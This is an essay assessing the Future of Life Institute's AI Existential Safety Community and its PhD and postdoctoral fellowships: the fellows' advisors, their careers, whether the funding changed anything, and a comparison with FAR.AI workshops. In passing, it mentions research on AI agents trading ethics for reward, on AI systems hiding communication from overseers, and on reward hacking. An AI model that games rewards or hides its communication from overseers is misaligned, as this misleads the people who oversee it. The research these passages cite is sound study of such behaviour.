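The appraisal is a short EA Forum post from 11 December 2022 by PabloAMC, evidently Pablo Antonio Moreno Casares, a member of the Community. He credited FLI with four benefits. The directory made public which academics were interested in AI safety and what techniques they specialised in. It improved the field's reputation by showing that academics considered the problem important and tractable. Together with the fellowships, it made the academic route into safety research clearer. It also helped researchers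 get to know each other, especially those who didn't live near one of the field's hubs.

Moreno Casares wrote the post to thank FLI, and he was helping to review its PhD fellowship applications that year, so he was hardly neutral. His FLI profile gives his affiliation as the Universidad Complutense de Madrid, so he probably belonged to the group he thought gained most, people far from a hub. But his role also let him see applications that outsiders can't. The bigger problem is that he was writing about 14 months after the launch, when the first fellows had barely started, so he could describe the Community's purpose much better than its achievements.

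### Mentors and contacts

Mentoring succeeds if a student finds an advisor, or a researcher finds a collaborator, whom they wouldn't have met otherwise. Moreno Casares thought that without FLI he would probably not have met Victor Veitch, a faculty member at the University of Chicago. The two applied for a couple of postdoctoral grants together, though Moreno Casares later postponed the plan. His account is quite good evidence for one contact, because he was in a position to know how they met. But it seems to be the only published case of this kind, and the contact led to grant applications rather than a job.

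The fellows' advisors look like stronger evidence at first. Six of the eight PhD fellows in the first class, from 2022, had an advisor who is now in the directory. According to the fellows' FLI profiles, at Berkeley Stuart Russell advised Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein, and Jacob Steinhardt advised Erik Jones and Alexander Pan. Dylan Hadfield-Menell advised Stephen Casper at MIT, and David Krueger advised Usman Anwar at Cambridge. The exceptions were Xin Cynthia Chen, who worked with Andreas Krause at ETH Zurich, and Zhijing Jin, whose advisor was Bernhard Schölkopf.

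Probably few of the six found their advisors through the directory. Filan announced the fellowships on the EA Forum on 21 September 2021 and PhD applications closed on 29 October, so the first applicants had less than six weeks to use it. Only Chen, Jenner, Pan and Treutlein are described in their profiles as incoming students. The other four were apparently enrolled already and presumably had advisors. Jenner had also worked with the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), which Russell founded, so he probably didn't need the directory to find Russell.

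It isn't clear whether the four professors were members in autumn 2021. All of them were in the directory by April 2024, but some may have joined because they already had a Buterin fellow or wanted one. At least one later fellow has advisors who aren't faculty members of the Community. Luke Bailey, who won a fellowship in 2024, names Tatsunori Hashimoto and Tengyu Ma as his advisors at Stanford.

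Members and fellows write papers together. Anwar, Casper and Chen, who were at universities in three countries, all worked on a 2023 paper about the limits of training language models with human feedback. Pan and nine co-authors wrote a benchmark that tests whether AI agents sacrifice ethical behaviour for reward, and three of those co-authors were in the directory by April 2024. Anwar's website lists a paper with Tegmark about detecting hidden communication by AI systems, and another with Adrià Garriga Alonso about how a reinforcement learning agent plans.

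Links like these would form in a successful network, but also in a small field without one. Casper and Chen had both spent time at CHAI, and Tegmark chairs FLI. Nobody seems to have recorded whether any of these collaborations began at a Community event. FLI could find out fairly easily by asking every member to name a student or collaborator they met through the Community and say how they would otherwise have met.

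Every fellow automatically becomes a member, but in April 2024 FLI listed none of the ten PhD fellows from the first two classes in the directory. An applicant who wanted to ask a current fellow about an advisor had to look on the fellowship pages instead.

### Applications and awards

Recruitment succeeds if it brings people into AI existential safety research who would otherwise have done something else. Gilgallon reported in *FLI November 2021 Newsletter* (2021) that FLI's first fellowship round drew almost 100 applications, PhD and postdoctoral combined, from people in 18 countries. FLI's current lists include nine people who won fellowships in that round, so if the lists are complete, about one applicant in 11 succeeded.

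In October 2026, FLI listed 21 fellows on its PhD and postdoctoral pages:

| Class | PhD fellows | Postdoctoral fellows |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 8 | 1 |
| 2023 | 2 | 1 |
| 2024 | 2 | 2 |
| 2025 | 2 | 0 |
| 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 17 | 4 |

FLI's list for 2023 has only two PhD fellows, a quarter of the previous year's number. The drop is surprising because Moreno Casares, who was apparently reviewing applications for that class, found most of those he read outstanding. He concluded that FLI should be able to expand the programme without lowering its quality. If the applications he read were typical, FLI wasn't short of good applicants. It may have had less money for the programme or set a higher bar, or some winners may have turned the fellowship down.

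He also noticed that the applications came mostly from a handful of universities. The awards were similarly concentrated, with six of the 17 PhD fellows at Berkeley, three at Oxford and two at Stanford. Some had come from far away. Jenner had studied in Heidelberg and Amsterdam, for example, and Chen took her first degree in Hong Kong. Still, the fellowships seem to have gone mainly to people already at places where the field was strong. Casper, Chen and Jenner had all worked with CHAI before FLI funded them, so FLI probably didn't recruit them to the subject.

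### What happened to the first class

The 2022 fellows have had the most time to build careers. Treutlein has worked on testing alignment methods at Anthropic since 2024, according to MATS's *Johannes Treutlein* page. Jenner joined Google DeepMind's AGI safety team in February 2025, according to MATS's *Erik Jenner* page. Jones appears as an Anthropic researcher on the Singapore Conference on AI's *Erik Jones* (2025) page. Pan says he works on safety at xAI while finishing his PhD.

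Casper is now an assistant professor of public policy at Harvard Kennedy School. He previously completed his doctorate at MIT and was a resident researcher at the UK AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing and research body. He also writes for the International AI Safety Report. Jin is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto. In April 2026, Anwar was in the final year of his PhD and inviting suggestions about what to do next.

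| 2022 fellow | Advisor in the directory? | Open Philanthropy paid half? | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usman Anwar | Yes | Yes | PhD student, Cambridge |
| Stephen Casper | Yes | No | Assistant professor, Harvard |
| Xin Cynthia Chen | No | Yes | PhD student, ETH Zurich |
| Erik Jenner | Yes | Yes | Google DeepMind |
| Zhijing Jin | No | Yes | Assistant professor, Toronto |
| Erik Jones | Yes | No | Anthropic |
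| Alexander Pan | Yes | No | xAI, while finishing a PhD |
| Johannes Treutlein | Yes | Yes | Anthropic |

Chen's position comes from an undated FLI profile and may be out of date.

Half the class therefore went to companies named in FLI's company pledge. Someone who wants good safety researchers inside those companies would call this a strong result. At least three of the four work on safety there, and Jenner and Treutlein moved less than three years into a PhD. By FLI's stated view, all four moves were a net negative for humanity. Yet in its notice about the pause, FLI lists "joining leading institutions" among its fellows' achievements, without naming them.

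FLI's list of the PhD fellows' research results isn't much help in judging their work. Eleven of its 15 papers come from Jin's lab. It omits everything by Jenner, Jones, Pan and Treutlein, although Pan's website alone has several papers on safety. It also includes a 2023 survey of alignment research by Yawen Duan, whom FLI puts in the class of 2026. Either Duan did that work well before the fellowship or FLI has the wrong year. FLI lists no results for postdocs.

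Jin's career comes closest to what FLI presumably hoped for. She won her fellowship as a PhD student at the Max Planck Institute in Germany and ETH Zurich. According to CIFAR's *Zhijing Jin* page, she became a Canada CIFAR AI Chair in 2025, a post funded by Canada's national AI strategy. CIFAR also credits her with an FLI postdoctoral fellowship in 2024–25, which is missing from FLI's list. By late April 2026 FLI had added her to the faculty section, so students looking for a mentor can now find a former fellow there.

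A professor can supervise many students over a career, so one case like this could eventually matter more than several fellows who go into other jobs. Jin's stated interests also seem to have moved towards FLI's subject. In an older version of her FLI profile, her research summary was about using language technology for social good and connecting it with causality. She now writes that she worries about "potentially catastrophic risks from superintelligent AI misalignment". But Open Philanthropy was already describing her research in terms of alignment in April 2022, so the change can't be entirely due to the fellowship.

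Casper has followed a similar path without appearing in the faculty section. Students who rely on the directory will miss him.

### Would they have done it anyway?

These careers might have happened without FLI. Its reviewers chose people who already looked likely to do well in safety research, and such people often do well whoever pays for their PhD. Membership isn't good evidence of FLI's influence either, since professors join because they are already interested.

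Five of the eight 2022 fellows (Anwar, Chen, Jenner, Jin and Treutlein) were also Open Phil AI Fellows, and FLI and Open Philanthropy split the cost equally, according to Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship* (2022) page. Without FLI, Open Philanthropy might well have paid for all five in full. In that case, the main effect of FLI's share was to save Open Philanthropy the cost of two and a half fellowships, which it could have spent on other students. That would still be useful, but it would benefit the careers of people FLI never chose.

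Open Philanthropy's class that year also included six people without Buterin Fellowships, who make a rough comparison group. One was Adam Gleave, who founded FAR.AI, the nonprofit where Garriga Alonso works. Another was Cassidy Laidlaw, a student of Russell and Anca Dragan at Berkeley. He has since proposed a new definition of reward hacking, which is when an AI scores well on a measure without achieving what its designers wanted. A third, Lauro Langosco, was doing a PhD on alignment with Krueger. So students were working on safety with professors who are now in the directory, with funding from outside FLI.

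The comparison is loose because Gleave was already in the fifth year of his PhD. Open Philanthropy also chose all 11 for their academic excellence and interest in AI's long-term effects. Still, the comparison suggests that a strong student in 2022 had other ways to fund this work. Open Philanthropy had awarded 22 such fellowships in the previous three years, so the academic route that Moreno Casares credited FLI with clarifying already existed. Bailey, the 2024 fellow, also holds a Stanford Graduate Fellowship.

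Casper, Jones and Pan don't appear in Open Philanthropy's class, so FLI may have made more difference to them. A fellowship can also change what someone works on, even if they would have done a PhD anyway. None of the three seems to have said publicly what they would have done without FLI's money.

FLI is better placed than anyone else to answer the question. It could compare the careers of shortlisted applicants who just missed an award with those of the weakest winners. If most of the applicants who missed out are also working on AI safety, the fellowships probably recruited few people. With only nine winners in the first round, one or two people changing jobs could reverse the result, but the comparison would still be much more informative than a list of successful fellows.

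Ordinary members receive so little from FLI that even a comparison like this would probably not detect any effect on their careers.

### Does the list make the subject more respectable?

Moreno Casares's argument about reputation is plausible. A PhD student whose committee thinks existential risk is science fiction can point out that Russell at Berkeley, Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon and Philip Torr at Oxford have all put their names on a public page about it. Respectability is perhaps the easiest benefit for a directory to provide, because the professors don't have to do anything more once they are listed.

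Showing that the community has helped build the field would require evidence that academics outside it had changed their minds, or that a department had become more willing to hire or admit people who work on the subject. The directory's growth to 64 faculty members isn't enough, because more professors may have joined after the subject had already become respectable for other reasons. FAR.AI's *Singapore Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) reports that Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI researchers, was once sceptical about AI risk and changed his mind after the release of ChatGPT and the advances that followed. Better AI systems have probably persuaded many more academics than the directory has.

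Casper's and Jin's appointments are better evidence that universities now accept this kind of work. But Harvard and Toronto presumably hired them for their research, and neither appointment is visibly connected to the directory.

The list may also understate academic interest. Krause, Schölkopf, Hashimoto and Ma have all supervised Buterin fellows but do not appear among the community's faculty members. They may have seen no reason to join, or preferred not to have a profile on FLI's website.

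FLI's politics could be one reason for a professor to hesitate. In *Our Position on AI* (2024), FLI opposes developing or deploying AI that poses large-scale and extreme risks to humanity. The Community's page, which lists the professors' names, linked to FLI's open letters in April 2024 and now links to this position instead. In the autumn of 2026, FLI's newsletters covered a "Pro-Human Assembly" that FLI had held in Washington, a new hub for AI litigation, and a legal brief FLI had filed in the New York Times's case against OpenAI.

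Members don't have to endorse any of this. Many joined before FLI published its current position, and some work for companies that FLI criticises. But a sceptical colleague may not know that and could easily assume that the researchers listed support FLI. This would do the most harm in departments where a student needs the names to persuade people. A neutral host, such as a university or a scientific society, would avoid this problem but might not have had the money or the interest to start the list.

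FLI's reputation can also suffer for reasons unrelated to AI. In January 2023, users of the EA Forum argued at length over an allegation that FLI had offered money to a far-right foundation. Tegmark's post in response, about what he called a "rejected grant proposal", drew 132 comments, while Moreno Casares's appraisal from the month before had none.

In March 2026 Buterin, the fellowships' namesake, whose 2021 gift made the programme possible, criticised FLI's turn towards politics, and Aguirre replied. Buterin's criticism shows that someone can support research on existential risk and still be uncomfortable with FLI's campaigning. A professor might reasonably be uncomfortable appearing on FLI's website for the same reason. As reported, neither Buterin nor Aguirre was talking about the Community, so the exchange isn't evidence about how well it works.

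Campaigning could conceivably help too. FLI is well known partly because of its open letters, and a professor who agrees with them may be more willing to join. The net effect depends on whether FLI attracts more academics than it puts off, and nobody seems to have asked academics about this.

### Another way to draw in academics

FAR.AI tries to reach academics by inviting them to meetings. It held its Vienna workshop on 21 July 2024, just before the International Conference on Machine Learning, because many of the people it wanted to reach were coming to the city anyway. The workshop had 129 participants, and about 250 researchers came to a social event afterwards (Tan, *Vienna Alignment Workshop 2024*, 2024). The following April, FAR.AI held a meeting in Singapore the day before another large machine-learning conference, and more than 150 researchers came.

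The series has kept growing. *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that more than 200 researchers, policymakers and industry experts attended the two-day event in March 2026. FAR.AI's *Past Events* page also lists a workshop in Seoul on 6 July.

This approach requires less commitment from an academic who is curious but unconvinced. A professor can spend a day listening to talks on making models robust or interpretable without publishing a statement about why they care about existential safety. People also meet in person. In *My First AI Safety Workshop*, a newcomer to the London event describes having far more conversations than planned, with people who were willing to talk regardless of seniority. The writer thinks FAR.AI's selectiveness helped, because everyone arrived with some trust in the others.

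That selectivity is also a limitation, since a student who doesn't get in or can't travel gets much less out of a workshop. Anyone can look through FLI's directory from anywhere, at any time, for a professor with the right interests. The directory is probably better for helping students find academics who are already interested in the field, while the workshops are probably better at interesting new ones.

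FAR.AI's evidence isn't much better than FLI's, though. It publishes attendance figures and summaries of talks, but its reports on the Vienna and Singapore workshops don't cover what participants did next. In each report, it simply states that the workshop "fostered a stronger community". The two networks also overlap. Russell, Krueger, Conitzer and Casper all spoke in Vienna, and Casper also spoke in Singapore, along with Tegan Maharaj and Weiyan Shi, who are both faculty members of the Community. If two of these researchers later took on a student together, FLI and FAR.AI could each plausibly claim to have introduced the two researchers.
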